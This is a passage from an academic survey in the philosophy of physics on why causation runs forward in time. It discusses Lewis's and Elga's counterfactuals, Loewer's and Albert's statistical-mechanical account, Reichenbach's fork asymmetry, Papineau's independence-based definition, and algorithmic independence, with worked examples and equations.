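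Elga (2001), in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, applies the ranking to a fried egg. At 8:00 Gretta cracks an egg onto a hot pan, and by 8:05 it has cooked. Elga asks what would have happened if she hadn't cracked it. He assumes deterministic laws, so a world that differs from ours at 8:00 differs at every time unless it contains a miracle. If a few extra neurons fire in Gretta's brain just before 8:00 and she puts the egg back in the refrigerator, the world matches ours exactly up to that small miracle. We could instead keep everything after 8:05 the same and put the miracle at 8:05. As with the burning match, Lewis would expect this to take a huge miracle, which would have to fabricate the cooked egg, Gretta's memory of cracking it and a neighbour's videotape. If he was right, the refrigerator world is the one most like ours, and only the future changes.

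But Elga argues that a tiny miracle at 8:05 is enough:

1. Take the state of the world at 8:05 and reverse every velocity. The egg now uncooks, vibrations in the pan and the air converge on it, and together they throw it up into its shell, which seals around it.
2. Hardly any of the microstates that look like a cooked egg on a pan behave like this. In phase space, those that do form minuscule specks and thin strands, so almost every microstate close to one of them is ordinary, with an egg that just sits there and cools.
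3. Some of these ordinary neighbours differ only in the positions of a few molecules in the pan. Those molecules bump into others in the wrong way, the disturbance spreads, and the converging waves never form.
4. Reverse the velocities again. The result differs from the actual state at 8:05 only in those few molecules, but in its past nobody ever cracked an egg onto the pan.

Just before 8:05, a world where Gretta never cracks the egg contains all the traces of her cracking it, though they are false. Lewis mistakenly assumed it would contain none. In this world, a puddle of rotten slime formed in the pan long ago, then slowly un-rotted and warmed up until it looked like a freshly fried egg. Gretta's memory and the neighbour's tape came about through similar coincidences. Elga expects the same of many everyday processes whose parts interact strongly, such as milk mixing into coffee or a balloon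 popping. So in many ordinary cases a small miracle can change the past as easily as the future.

The obvious problem with the slime world is that entropy falls there on a large scale. *Fried Eggs, Thermodynamics, and the Special Sciences* proposes excluding it by treating the second law as a law of a special science and letting such laws count towards similarity. In *Counterfactuals and the second law*, Loewer considers counting the Past Hypothesis itself as a law, but he doesn't think this rescues Lewis's account. There may be worlds that begin with low entropy, match ours until Nixon presses the button, and then rejoin our history exactly after one more small miracle, with no trace of what he did. They would need an extremely unlikely fluctuation, and Loewer can't prove that they exist. But Lewis's test depends on the single most similar world, so one such world would be enough to make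 "there would have been a war" false, whereas it would have almost no effect on a test based on probabilities.

### Working out a decision

Albert, Loewer and Douglas Kutach developed tests of this kind, although Kutach later gave the view up. In Loewer's version, "if I decided on $D$ at time $t$, the probability of $B$ would be $x$" is true when

$$P(B \mid M_t \wedge D_t) = x.$$

Here $M_t$ is the macrostate of the whole world at $t$. The probability $P$ incorporates the laws of motion, the Past Hypothesis and a uniform probability distribution over the initial microstates compatible with that hypothesis. The formula is the same whether $B$ lies in the past or the future. Fernandes explains in *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals* that such neutrality is appealing because, if the method doesn't refer to past or future, any asymmetry in the results seems to come from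 the world.

Loewer treats a decision as a brain event that is too small to show up in the macrostate but is amplified into a bodily movement. He also assumes that all the available decisions are equally likely given the macrostate and that the agent directly controls which one occurs, though he allows that this control may be a fiction.

Consider the owner of the burned-down house, who at noon on the day after the fire is wondering whether to phone a demolition firm. The macrostate at noon includes the charred walls, the fire brigade's log and the owner with the phone in her hand. Stradis (2022), in *Backward Causation*, sets out Albert's version of the calculation as a procedure, and it carries over to her case with small changes. Spread probability evenly over the microstates that fit the macrostate at noon, and discard those that didn't evolve from the low-entropy beginning. Separate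 the microstates in which she is deciding to phone from those in which she is deciding not to. Then run each group forward a week and back a day, and see what share of it contains the event in question. With made-up but plausible numbers, the result might be:

| Event | If she phones | If she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Site cleared within a week | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| House on fire the day before | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |

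The future differs between the groups because the difference in her neurons spreads to her hand, the phone line and eventually a bulldozer. The macrostate at noon doesn't fix whether the site will be cleared. The past is nearly the same in both groups because they share a macrostate that includes the char and the brigade's log, and almost every microstate with those records and a low-entropy beginning has a fire in its past. If we hadn't discarded the microstates without a low-entropy beginning, the char would probably have formed by itself in both groups, like the ice cube in lukewarm water. Small differences could also spread as easily towards last week as towards next week.

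Loewer draws the result as a tree. Microscopic histories never split, because the laws are deterministic, but histories described by macrostates have one trunk in the past and many branches in the future.

The owner doesn't need to know any of this physics. Paul Horwich had complained that it was a mystery why anyone would have evolved a way of thinking as baroque as Lewis's ranking. Loewer can answer that people are more likely to get what they want if their expectations are close to the probabilities in $P$, and that rules of thumb such as "demolition firms turn up if you pay them" bring us close enough.

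### Causes that are not decisions

For an event that isn't a decision, such as a forest fire starting at noon, Loewer goes back to the latest moment at which a difference as small as a decision could have led to such a fire. He then asks how probable the later damage is, given the fire and the macrostate at that earlier moment. This method refers to past and future, but he argues that it only extends an asymmetry he has already derived for decisions.

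Frisch (2005), in *Counterfactuals and the Past Hypothesis*, objects that a fair test of backward influence would start from a macrostate *after* the supposed change, and that the tree doesn't then protect the past. Suppose the eight ball now lies in the corner pocket of a billiard table. Let $C$ be the supposition that it did not roll in a second ago, and $E$ the supposition that the cue ball did not strike it just before that. If $M$ is the present macrostate, the rules of probability give

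$$P(E \mid C \wedge M) \le \frac{P(E \mid M)}{P(C \mid M)}.$$

According to the tree, the present macrostate makes $E$ extremely improbable. But it also makes $C$ extremely improbable. If each has a probability of one in a million, the right-hand side is 1, so the missing strike could be practically certain given that the ball did not roll in. We can rule this out only if $C$ is far more probable than $E$, but then the present would fix the last second less firmly than the second before it. Frisch thinks this is the wrong way round, and he seems to be right.

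So the account works best for decisions and has to extend the result to everything else. Loewer thinks this is natural, because decisions are what we control. But it means that a star exploding in a galaxy without people is a cause only by analogy with a decision.

### Atlantis and the unrecorded past

If the past is beyond our influence only because of records, an event that left none should be open to influence. Frisch's gas is an example once it has spread through both chambers. Price and Weslake report that Frisch thinks such cases are common, because systems keep settling into equilibrium, and that the histories look more like a web than a tree. He also points out that the Past Hypothesis requires only that the universe started in some suitable low-entropy state, and nobody has shown that nearly all the microstates compatible with the present came from the same one.

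In practice, a label on the container or somebody's memory usually records which chamber the gas started in. Even without such a record, nobody could exploit the dependence. Loewer accepts that if Nixon had pressed the button, the past would almost certainly have been different in some microscopic respects, but he denies that this gives anyone control. Control requires a correlation between deciding on an outcome and getting it, and some reason to believe in that correlation. To choose where the gas had been, an experimenter would have to know how to rearrange an enormous number of molecules.

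Kutach described a stranger case, in which Atlantis existed but left no trace, and you have just kept your fingers still. Had you clicked them, the macrostate would still have contained no trace of Atlantis, so Atlantis would very probably not have existed. Albert's account, as Stradis reconstructs it, uses the same counterfactual test for causation as Lewis's, so keeping your fingers still seems to have caused Atlantis.

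Albert replies that nobody could tell, because without records we have no reason to believe in Atlantis and so could never recognise a case of having caused it. This deals with the practical worry. A lottery result that left no trace could never pay out, and once there is a trace, our present choices hardly affect the probability of the result. But the reply is weak as an account of causation, because it implies something very hard to believe, whether or not anyone can check it. On Albert's account, your fingers have nothing to do with Atlantis while a single potsherd survives, but once someone grinds it to dust and scatters the traces, everyone who sits still is helping to cause an ancient city.

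Stradis adds that such cases would be common. If a carp splashed in the Yangtze during the Tang dynasty and no record survives, then your keeping still caused that too, along with countless other forgotten events. He responds by denying that the records are gone. The splash makes a ripple, the ripple startles a dragonfly, and a frog eats the dragonfly. Each later trace is less reliable and harder to recognise, but the traces multiply, so together they may still make the splash highly probable. He admits that he assumes this multiplication without proving it, and that a dust grain falling on Mars might leave no records. For Albert, however, records are *macroscopic* states. When a ripple dies away, it leaves mostly a slight difference in how the water molecules move, which the macrostate omits. Frisch's gas loses its record in the same way, and having more traces doesn't help if they all end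 up microscopic.

Loewer's solution is simpler. He compares the probability of Atlantis given one decision with its probability given another, and both are tiny. Lifting a finger makes no difference to the probability, so it has no influence on Atlantis. The puzzle arises only if we compare what actually happened with what the surviving evidence would lead us to expect in the imagined case. Comparing two probabilities calculated in the same way seems clearly better, and it also resolves the carp example.

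### Cases where the action is the record

This comparison doesn't settle every case. Frisch (2007), in *Does a Low-Entropy Constraint Prevent Us from Influencing the Past?*, describes a pianist playing a piece in which a melody occurs twice, with a different ending each time. She can't remember whether she has played the melody once or twice, but she knows that she always plays the piece correctly. If her choice of ending is the only record of what she has played, then choosing the first ending makes it nearly certain that she has played the melody once, and choosing the second makes it nearly certain that she has played it twice. The probability of a past event therefore differs between her two decisions. She also knows which ending she is choosing, so the case can't be dismissed on the grounds that the influence is unrecognisable.

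Albert answered that this isn't control, because she can't profit from it. Fernandes then constructed a case, which Stradis also discusses, where you do profit. A camera films a fly, and a screen shows where it was a moment earlier. A scientist watching the screen pays you if the fly passed your face. You are an expert swatter who swats only when a fly has just gone by. If your swatting and the screen are the only records of where the fly was, then your decision to swat seems to cause the fly to have passed your face a moment ago, and so to earn you the money.

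Stradis replies that other records nearly always exist. An action can't reliably reflect the past unless something in the brain has carried the information forward, and light and air currents carry it as well. If we keep those records fixed and change only the decision, a pianist plays the wrong ending or a swatter swats at nothing. Stradis grants that backward causation would be likely if there were no other records, but says that we generally couldn't know we were in such a situation.

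This is plausible for real pianists and real flies, but an intervention gives a cleaner answer. If a coin decides whether you swat, you will swat just as often when there was no fly, and the money will no longer be correlated with the swat. The swat will still have the same effect on a fly that is still there. The swat was correlated with the past only because you had seen the fly, and the coin removes that correlation. But this reply assumes that the coin is independent of where the fly was, which the account would still have to derive from the low-entropy beginning.

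### Influence nobody can use

Kutach (2010), in *The Asymmetry of Influence*, thinks we should stop trying to argue away influence on the past. He holds that we do influence the past, in several respectable senses, but never in a way that helps us get anything we want. We already accept forward influences that nobody could detect, such as the pull of a person's body on Jupiter, because the laws that produce the detectable ones also imply these. The same laws usually make earlier states depend on later ones, so he sees no reason not to call that influence too. He compares "nothing can affect the past" with "boulders are solid". We call a boulder solid because it is solid for nearly every practical purpose, even though it is mostly empty space.

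Kutach must then show that backward influence is always useless. He expects every instance to be too weak or too chaotic, to follow no regularity that we could discover, or to be ordinary forward influence under another description. As an example of the last case, if a photograph of a woman had shown her in a hat, she would very probably have been wearing one, but only because wearing a hat affects the photograph.

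A more ambitious scheme would be to influence the present or the future by way of the past. In *Backtracking Influence*, Kutach (2010) argues that such detours never add anything. He measures influence as a difference between two probabilities,

$$p_C(E) - p_{\neg C}(E),$$

where $C$ might be a complete state of the surroundings in which someone throws a rock at a lake, $\neg C$ the same state without the throw, and $E$ ripples ten seconds later. The deterministic case shows why detours add nothing. Let $p$ be the complete present state and $U_t$ the evolution through $t$ seconds. Going back $a$ seconds and then forward $a + b$ seconds gives

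$$U_{a+b}\,U_{-a}\,p = U_b\,p,$$

which is where $p$ would have led directly. Kutach argues for the general result, including laws that involve chance, without assuming any difference between past and future.

Price and Weslake had earlier defended the opposite conclusion. They argued that if you had lifted your little finger a moment ago, some atoms would have been in slightly different places billions of years ago, and those differences could since have grown large enough to alter remote parts of the present. The two arguments conflict because they keep different things fixed. Kutach's $C$ and $\neg C$ agree about everything except the small region of the action, so the detour can only lead back to the same surroundings. Price and Weslake object that keeping the rest of the present fixed rules out simultaneous influence by fiat. Kutach's algebra doesn't answer this objection, because it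 starts from states that already agree elsewhere.

The practical asymmetry is probably what most people mean by saying that the past is fixed, and Kutach explains it well if his list of defects is complete. But that is hard to establish, and the list is a poor guide to what physicists should find when they control single particles. Ismael finds that her asymmetry also emerges only in a coarse description. The philosopher of physics Emily Adlam has objected that a merely statistical ban on influencing the past is therefore too weak, since no experiment on individual particles has clearly influenced the past either.

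### Does the account explain records or assume them?

Price and Weslake doubt that a boundary condition could take away our influence, and they support this with an old story in which you are certain to meet Death at noon. That morning you are in Aleppo, about to board a flight to Damascus, and Death, who travels only by road, is already on his way to one of the two cities. If the meeting is guaranteed by law, then by boarding the plane you seem to settle which city he has been travelling towards all morning. The fixed future takes away some of your options, but it also gives you a new power over Death's movements. By symmetry, they argue, a fixed past should give us new powers over earlier events.

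By the paper's own account, the story depends on your not knowing where Death is heading. If you had a reliable record of him on the Damascus road, it would be much harder to think of your choice as settling his direction. We have many such records of the actual past. A boundary condition alone therefore doesn't put anything beyond our influence, and the account's success depends on how well it explains why the present contains records of the past but not of the future.

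Albert, whose explanation Loewer adopts, gives the example of a footprint on a beach. We can infer that somebody walked there only if we assume that the sand was soft and damp beforehand. Albert calls this the *ready condition*. Every record needs one, and it must hold on the other side of the recorded event from the record itself. For the neighbour's recording, the ready condition is a blank videotape. We might know that the tape was blank from another record, but that record needs its own ready condition. The regress ends with the Past Hypothesis, which Albert calls "the mother of all ready conditions". Since no comparable condition holds at the other end of time, nothing in the present can serve as a record of the future in this sense.

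This explains how inferences from traces can be reliable even though the laws and the even spread of probability would by themselves make them worthless. It doesn't explain why there are so many small, self-contained traces. Frisch points out that even if the whole present macrostate fixes the whole past macrostate, it doesn't follow that any small part of the present fixes any small part of the past. In a relativistic theory, inferring an event from the laws alone would require a complete cross-section of the region its effects could have reached by now. Yet a few surviving texts are enough for us to know that Caesar died on the Ides of March. Loewer partly agrees. He says that the Past Hypothesis and the laws of motion are not enough to produce recording systems, but that the hypothesis removes an obstacle to them.

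Stradis derives the direction of causation from the asymmetry of records, which he takes as given. This isn't circular, because Albert defines a record by what it allows us to infer, not by what caused it. But the argument rests mostly on that asymmetry, which Stradis doesn't fully derive.

The evidence for the Past Hypothesis raises a different worry about circularity. Loewer presents the hypothesis as a conjecture supported by its predictions and its fit with cosmology. But cosmologists learn about the early universe from records, such as old light in their telescopes, and those records are trustworthy only if something like the Past Hypothesis is true. In Elga's slime world, the evidence at 8:05 looks exactly as it does in ours, and we couldn't use any further trace to tell the two worlds apart, because that trace could be as misleading as the egg. The hypothesis is therefore closer to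 a condition for trusting any evidence than to a result that evidence supports independently. This is a good reason to accept it, since otherwise we would have to distrust every memory and document we have.

### Rebuilding causal graphs

Counterfactuals about single decisions are still far from the networks of causes that scientists draw. Heitmann (2024) tries to connect the two in his Oxford thesis, *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Causation*. He combines Loewer's conditionals with structural causal models, in which arrows connect variables and the effects of interventions show the arrows' direction.

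He illustrates why the direction of an arrow isn't just a matter of dates with a standard set of figures about a drug:

| Blood pressure | Recovered without the drug | Recovered with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| High | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

The drug seems to help patients overall, yet it seems to harm both those with low and those with high blood pressure. Suppose that blood pressure influences who takes the drug, perhaps because high pressure makes people irritable and forgetful. We should then compare patients with similar blood pressure and weight each group by its share of all 700 patients, which is 51 per cent for low pressure and 49 per cent for high. If everyone took the drug, the expected recovery rate would be

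$$0.51 \times 0.867 + 0.49 \times 0.688 \approx 0.78,$$

against about 0.83 if nobody did. So the drug is harmful. But if the drug lowers blood pressure, and this is one of the ways it works, the figures for all patients are the right ones and the drug is beneficial. The same data support opposite conclusions depending on which way the arrow runs, and what settles it is what would happen if everyone had to take the drug. That question doesn't mention which came first.

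Heitmann then uses Loewer's probabilities to work out what would happen under an intervention. Structural causal models normally assign definite results to interventions, so he first generalises them to allow probabilities. He then holds the macrostate fixed, varies one variable and checks which other variables' probabilities change. If the tree is right, those variables lie in the future, so the arrows point from earlier to later. A graph whose arrows all point forwards in time also can't contain a loop. Researchers who use causal models normally assume both properties, and Heitmann gives a physical reason for them.

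The success of Heitmann's argument depends on the ideas he borrows. He treats causation as a macroscopic phenomenon and works with classical mechanics, so we can't draw conclusions about single quantum particles from his graphs. Frisch's billiard example also matters more here than it did for decisions, because most of the variables in a scientist's graph are visible quantities such as blood pressure. Heitmann himself raises the philosopher James Woodward's worry that we may be unable to say exactly which interventions count without already knowing some of the causal structure around them. To test the drug, for example, we have to assign it by a method that has no connection with recovery except through the drug.

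Heitmann also aims to derive the causal Markov condition, a disputed principle about how causes show up in statistics. Under this condition, once we know a variable's direct causes, only its effects can give us more information about it. For example, two symptoms of a disease should be independent among patients who have it, provided nothing else connects the symptoms. If the derivation works, a low-entropy beginning and an even spread of probability also account for the pattern that lets researchers infer causes from data without intervening.

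## Is the real source the independence of separate causes?

A coin toss that decides whether you swat at a fly, or who takes a drug, can reveal what causes what only if the toss is independent of everything else that matters. We rely on this kind of independence all the time. Things with no shared history are uncorrelated, but they often become correlated once they have interacted. Some philosophers and physicists think this asymmetry gives causation its direction, and that the rise of entropy is at most part of the explanation. The idea goes back to Hans Reichenbach, a German-born philosopher of physics whose book *The Direction of Time* was published posthumously in 1956.

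### Two kinds of fork

Reichenbach observed that when two events happen together more often than they would by chance, and neither causes the other, they usually share an earlier cause. Suppose two neighbouring houses get their power from one substation, which fails on 100 nights out of 1,000. On those nights each house goes dark with probability 0.8, because each has a backup battery that works one time in five. On other nights each goes dark with probability 0.1, because of its own faults.

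| | Both dark | Only the first | Only the second | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substation fails (100 nights) | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Substation works (900 nights) | 9 | 81 | 81 | 729 |
| All nights | 73 | 97 | 97 | 733 |

Each house is dark on 170 nights. If the houses were independent, they would be dark together on about 29 nights (0.17 × 0.17 × 1,000), but they are dark together on 73. On nights when the substation fails, both houses are dark 64 per cent of the time, which is exactly 0.8 × 0.8, so on those nights knowing whether one house is dark doesn't help predict whether the other is. The same is true on nights when the substation works, so the failure screens off one house from the other.

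In general, an event $C$ accounts for the correlation between $A$ and $B$ in this way if

$$P(A\wedge B\mid C)=P(A\mid C)\,P(B\mid C),\qquad P(A\wedge B\mid \neg C)=P(A\mid \neg C)\,P(B\mid \neg C),$$

and $C$ makes both $A$ and $B$ more probable. The size of the correlation then follows:

$$P(A\wedge B)-P(A)P(B)=P(C)\,P(\neg C)\,\big[P(A\mid C)-P(A\mid\neg C)\big]\big[P(B\mid C)-P(B\mid\neg C)\big].$$

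For the two houses this is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.044, which matches the table.

Taking a shared effect into account, by contrast, creates a correlation between causes that had none. Suppose a lamp stays dark if its bulb or its fuse has blown, and that each fault is present on 100 evenings out of 1,000, independently of the other. Both are present on 10 evenings, and the lamp is dark on 190. Each fault is present on about 53 per cent of the dark evenings, so if the faults were independent on those evenings, both would be present on about 53 of them, not 10. If the lamp is dark and the fuse is intact, the bulb must have blown.

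The formulas contain no reference to time, so a later event could satisfy them as well as an earlier one. We could imagine a street whose houses kept going dark together without any common source, where the correlation vanished only once we took into account something that happened afterwards. We don't seem to find such streets. This is the fork asymmetry, a fact about statistics and dates that we can state without using the word "cause".

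The link between correlation and causation has exceptions. Bread prices in London and sea levels in Venice are correlated because both have risen since 1800, but nobody thinks they have a common cause. Measurements on entangled quantum particles show correlations that no state of their common source screens off. Causes can also be present without correlations. Contraceptive pills can cause blood clots directly, but they also prevent pregnancies, which can cause clots too. If these two effects happened to balance, taking the pill would be uncorrelated with clots.

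### Laws with independent inputs

The philosopher David Papineau once thought causation was nothing more than a pattern of correlations, but cases like the contraceptive pill changed his mind. He now looks for the direction of causation in the laws that produce the correlations.

Woodward (2022) introduces the problem of explanatory direction with a puzzle that the philosopher Carl Hempel discussed in 1965. A flagpole of height $h$ casts a shadow of length $s = h/\tan\theta$ when the sun stands at angle $\theta$. We can calculate the height from the shadow as easily as the shadow from the height, yet only the height explains the shadow. One answer is that the pole's height and the sun's angle vary independently of each other, whereas the shadow's length varies with the angle. On this view, the height and the angle are the inputs, and the shadow's length is the output.

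Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, turns this thought into a definition. Take weight $W$, anxiety $A$ and blood pressure $H$, each measured from its average, and suppose that

$$W=e_W,\qquad A=e_A,\qquad H=aW+bA+e_H.$$

The $e$ terms are outside influences, which include all the fine detail needed to make the equations exact. We can rearrange the same equations so that blood pressure comes first:

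$$H=e^*_H,\qquad W=\tfrac1a H+e^*_W,\qquad A=\tfrac1b H+e^*_A.$$

Both sets impose the same constraints, but the second requires $e^*_H=ae_W+be_A+e_H$ and $e^*_W=-(be_A+e_H)/a$, which both contain $e_A$ and $e_H$. If $a=b=1$ and the original outside terms are independent with equal variance, the correlation between $e^*_H$ and $e^*_W$ is about −0.82. On Papineau's definition, one quantity causes another if it comes before it in a chain of laws with independent outside terms. Only the original order has independent outside terms, so weight and anxiety are causes of blood pressure.

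The first half of Reichenbach's observation now follows. Quantities that depend on separate sets of outside terms must be independent, because the outside terms are independent of each other. So if two quantities are correlated, one must depend on the other or both must depend on something else. The definition also allows for the contraceptive pill example, because two influences can cancel while both remain in the equations.

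The independence of separate causes also helps explain why the present contains so many separate traces of a single past event, which the Past Hypothesis doesn't explain. The char, the smoke and the neighbour's memory all depend on the fire, so they are generally correlated with it and with one another. But the match and the dry timber that jointly caused the fire needn't be correlated with each other. In *The Statistical Nature of Causation*, Papineau (2022) argues that this is why events leave many traces and have few advance signs, and that the asymmetry Lewis relied on is therefore a consequence of causal direction and can't be its source.

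However, independence doesn't always pick out one order. If the outside terms in the blood pressure example follow bell curves, with the same strengths as before, then the equations

$$H=e_1,\qquad W=\tfrac13H+e_2,\qquad A=\tfrac12H-\tfrac12W+e_3$$

fit all the data equally well, and their outside terms are independent too. In this version blood pressure causes weight and anxiety. Weight and anxiety come out uncorrelated only because two links cancel, with the shared dependence on blood pressure contributing +½ to their covariance and the direct link −½. One would like to dismiss that as a freak, but Papineau can't say that such cancellations are impossible, since he accepts them in the case of the pill. In the 2022 paper he requires instead that a genuine causal system can be extended to further variables. He offers it as a hypothesis, which he doesn't prove, that systems with the wrong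 order always fail this test. In 2025 he adds that some of them aren't really lawlike, and leaves the details for elsewhere. His book *Causation*, Papineau (2026), presents the theory at length as one of "directed regularities". The success of the definition depends on whether these extra requirements can exclude every wrong order without referring to causes.

Even if they can, this only orders quantities as causes and effects, and doesn't explain why the independent inputs always come *earlier*. Papineau treats that as a further fact, and in 2022 he suggested that quantum chance explains it. When a quantum system in a superposition interacts with something large, it appears to settle on one of the superposed possibilities. Such events usually happen in unconnected places, so their results are independent. The definite result also always comes after the superposition.

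This is a sketch, as he more or less admits, and it relies on a second asymmetry that also needs explaining. It also fits some versions of quantum theory better than others. In David Bohm's version, which is deterministic, the apparent chance comes from an assumption about how the particles were distributed at the start, so the independence would again depend on an initial condition. Papineau points in that direction in the 2025 paper, where he notes that the standard explanations of thermodynamic behaviour already combine deterministic equations with independent microscopic initial conditions. He takes the prevalence of such behaviour as a reason to expect independent inputs throughout nature.

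### What the present screens off

Ismael's account also relies on screening off, but in hers the thing that does the screening is the present state of the world. Fix the present macrostate $M$ and the low-entropy beginning $L$. Then choose some variable, cut it off from its future, set it to one value or another, and ask whether the probability of a past event $B$ changes. Ismael argues that it won't, so that for two settings $a$ and $a'$,

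$$P(B\mid M, L, a)\approx P(B\mid M, L, a').$$

The reason is the same as in Loewer's account of decisions, where the records in $M$, together with $L$, already make the recorded past almost certain.

Frisch's gas, which has left no record of the chamber it started in, is a problem here too. Given the macrostate, the probability of each chamber is not close to 0 or 1, so a change today could in principle shift it. We still don't expect a coin tossed today to be correlated with the chamber. This is justified because the microscopic details that decide how the coin lands have no connection with where the gas started, which is initial independence again. So Ismael's argument protects the recorded past but needs an added assumption about independence to cover the unrecorded past.

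Her argument also depends on describing the world by its ordinary macrostates. She points out that if we could choose any description, we could reverse the arrow. We could follow all the microstates in an ordinary macrostate for a hundred years, reverse them, and call the resulting set a macrostate. Under that description, entropy falls over the next century. But the set would consist of extremely fine, tangled threads in phase space. She replies that creatures who gather and use information have good reason to track the ordinary macrostates, because those carry the patterns that make prediction possible.

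### Does independence come from low entropy?

Supporters of the Past Hypothesis can derive initial independence from their own assumptions. They spread probability evenly over all the microstates that fit the early macrostate. If that macrostate restricts two regions separately, to phase-space volumes $V_1$ and $V_2$, then the probability density for the pair is

$$\frac{1}{V_1V_2}=\frac1{V_1}\times\frac1{V_2},$$

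so the regions are independent. Later correlations must then come from interactions.

But this derivation uses only the even spread of probability, not the low entropy of the early universe, so it would work just as well for a universe that began in equilibrium. In one respect independence even conflicts with low entropy, because mutual information lowers the entropy of a pair of systems. For given separate entropies, the pair has the most entropy when the systems are independent. A universe like ours therefore has to begin orderly in its large-scale features and as disorderly as possible in its details. This fits Wallace's view that the explanation lies in the randomness of the early universe.

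A small reversible system can show what each ingredient contributes. The system has two bits and a device that flips the second bit whenever the first is 1. Using the device twice restores the original state, so the rule is reversible. The first bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so it has an entropy of one bit, and the second starts independently of it.

| Chance that the second bit starts as 1 | Sum of the separate entropies before (bits) | Sum after (bits) | Mutual information after (bits) |
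|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.47 | 2 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

In the top row, the second bit starts blank and becomes a perfect record of the first. The record is poorer when the second bit is only probably blank at the start. In the bottom row, the two bits are independent at both the start and the end, so nothing distinguishes the two directions. The bits start out independent in every row, but they become correlated only where their separate entropies can rise.

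The best answer to how the two ideas are related seems to me to be that low entropy makes an arrow possible and independence at one end of a process determines which way it points, though this answer comes from a toy model. It also fits Fernandes's conclusion in *The Temporal Asymmetry of Causation* that neither the fork asymmetry nor statistical mechanics gives a complete explanation by itself.

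In *Temporal asymmetry and causality*, the philosopher of physics Wayne Myrvold (2021) proposes that we assume the influences arriving at a system are independent of one another, rather than appeal to the early universe. We can make this assumption at any time without a hypothesis about the past, and he thinks it is closer to how physicists study the approach to equilibrium. The underlying puzzle, as Myrvold (2019) describes it in *Explaining Thermodynamics*, is that the microscopic laws always keep different states different, yet large-scale traces of the past disappear, as when two cups of coffee that started at different temperatures both end up at room temperature. In his view, this isn't surprising if systems are open to their surroundings, but we need to explain why we can predict anything from large-scale data alone.

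An advantage of the proposal is that it can explain why a cup cools without requiring us to know how the universe began. But the assumption of independence doesn't hold at every time. If we applied it to the scattered nuclei in a spin echo just before the second pulse, we would wrongly predict that the signal never returns. We would also get the wrong direction of heat flow for the correlated nuclei in chloroform. It fails in both cases because an earlier event correlated the parts. So the assumption has to be that influences are independent unless something in their past connected them, which treats past and future differently from the start. Myrvold accepts this and locates the asymmetry in the notion of explanation itself. Whether causation can explain independence in this way is a separate dispute.

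### Branch systems

Reichenbach's own explanation falls between those that rely on a special beginning and those that rely on an assumption we can make at any time. Fernandes (2022), in *How to explain the direction of time*, defends an updated version. The original starts from the fact that the universe as a whole is now on a long slope of its entropy curve. Parts of the universe, such as a thermos of coffee or a box of gas, split off, stay nearly isolated for a while and then rejoin their surroundings. Reichenbach called these parts branch systems, and he assumed that nearly all of them have low entropy at one end of their isolation and high entropy at the other. He wanted to show that entropy increases in the same direction of time in all of them and in the universe as a whole.

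To do this, Reichenbach needed one more assumption, which he called a lattice of mixture. The states of many similar boxes of gas can be arranged in a table, with a row for each box and a column for each moment. We might want to know how likely a box is to have most of its gas on the left, given that it did a moment ago. In a lattice of mixture, we can find this out by comparing many boxes at one time instead of watching one box for a long time. Reichenbach thought this would hold because the same kind of shuffling goes on in every box.

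Fernandes explains that the matching works in only one direction of time, because the boxes may have started out in special states. One can say this without calling that direction "the future", but it is still an asymmetry, and it looks very much like initial independence in another form. Reichenbach's derivation also has a gap, because he claimed that the slopes of the branches must match the slope of the universe but used premises that mention only the branches. Fernandes fills the gap using Albert's probabilities for the microstates of the whole universe.

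The result requires a long entropy slope but, unlike Albert's account, no particular first state. A universe with no beginning, like the one in Carroll and Chen's model, could satisfy it. Fernandes argues that this is the least asymmetry we have to assume, and that it explains records better than the Past Hypothesis. The first claim is persuasive about low entropy, but the account still requires both ingredients of the two-bit example, a slope and a kind of independence that holds in only one direction.

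### A starting state that is unrelated to the law

In *Algorithmic independence of initial condition and dynamical law in thermodynamics and causal inference*, Janzing, Chaves and Schölkopf (2016) extend the idea of independence to a system's initial state and the law that governs it. They measure the entropy of a single microstate $s$ by $K(s)$, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a description of it. This requires neither macrostates nor probabilities, though in practice nobody can calculate $K$ exactly. They postulate that knowing the initial state doesn't help you describe the law more briefly, or the other way round, unless something prepared the state with the law in mind.

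If the law $D$ is reversible, it follows that entropy can't fall. Write $K(s\mid D)$ for the length of the shortest program that prints $s$ when the law is already available. Then, ignoring a small constant,

$$K(s)=K(s\mid D)=K(D(s)\mid D)\le K(D(s)).$$

The first step is the postulate. The second holds because the law lets us compute the final state from the initial one and vice versa. The last holds because extra information never makes the shortest description longer.

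Suppose particles fill a block of 20 by 30 cells in the corner of a 100 by 100 grid. Describing this arrangement takes about nine bits, plus a fixed amount to explain what the two numbers mean, whereas a typical arrangement of the grid takes about 10,000 bits. A reversible law can scramble the block, and its inverse can reassemble it. Anyone who knows the law can therefore describe the scrambled state briefly, as "whatever the inverse turns into a 20 by 30 block". This means the scrambled state contains information about the law, so the postulate rules it out as a starting point.

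A low-entropy beginning is a special case of independence between the initial state and the law. A state can't share more information with the law than the state itself contains, so a very simple state must be almost independent of the law. But independence doesn't require low entropy. A completely random initial state is also independent of the law, and its entropy can't increase because it is already at its maximum.

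Their preprint of the same title (2015) gives an example where independence reveals the direction of a process and a simple entropy test gets it wrong. Particles fly towards a bumpy wall and bounce back, crossing a line at position $x$ on the way in and $y=f(x)$ on the way out. Suppose that the incoming positions are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that $f(x)=x^2$. The entropy of the positions then changes by

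$$\int_0^1\ln f'(x)\,dx=\int_0^1\ln(2x)\,dx=\ln2-1\approx-0.31.$$

Anyone who measured only positions and assumed that entropy rises would conclude that the particles were travelling the other way. (The entropy of positions and momenta together stays the same.) But only the outgoing positions contain information about the shape of the wall.

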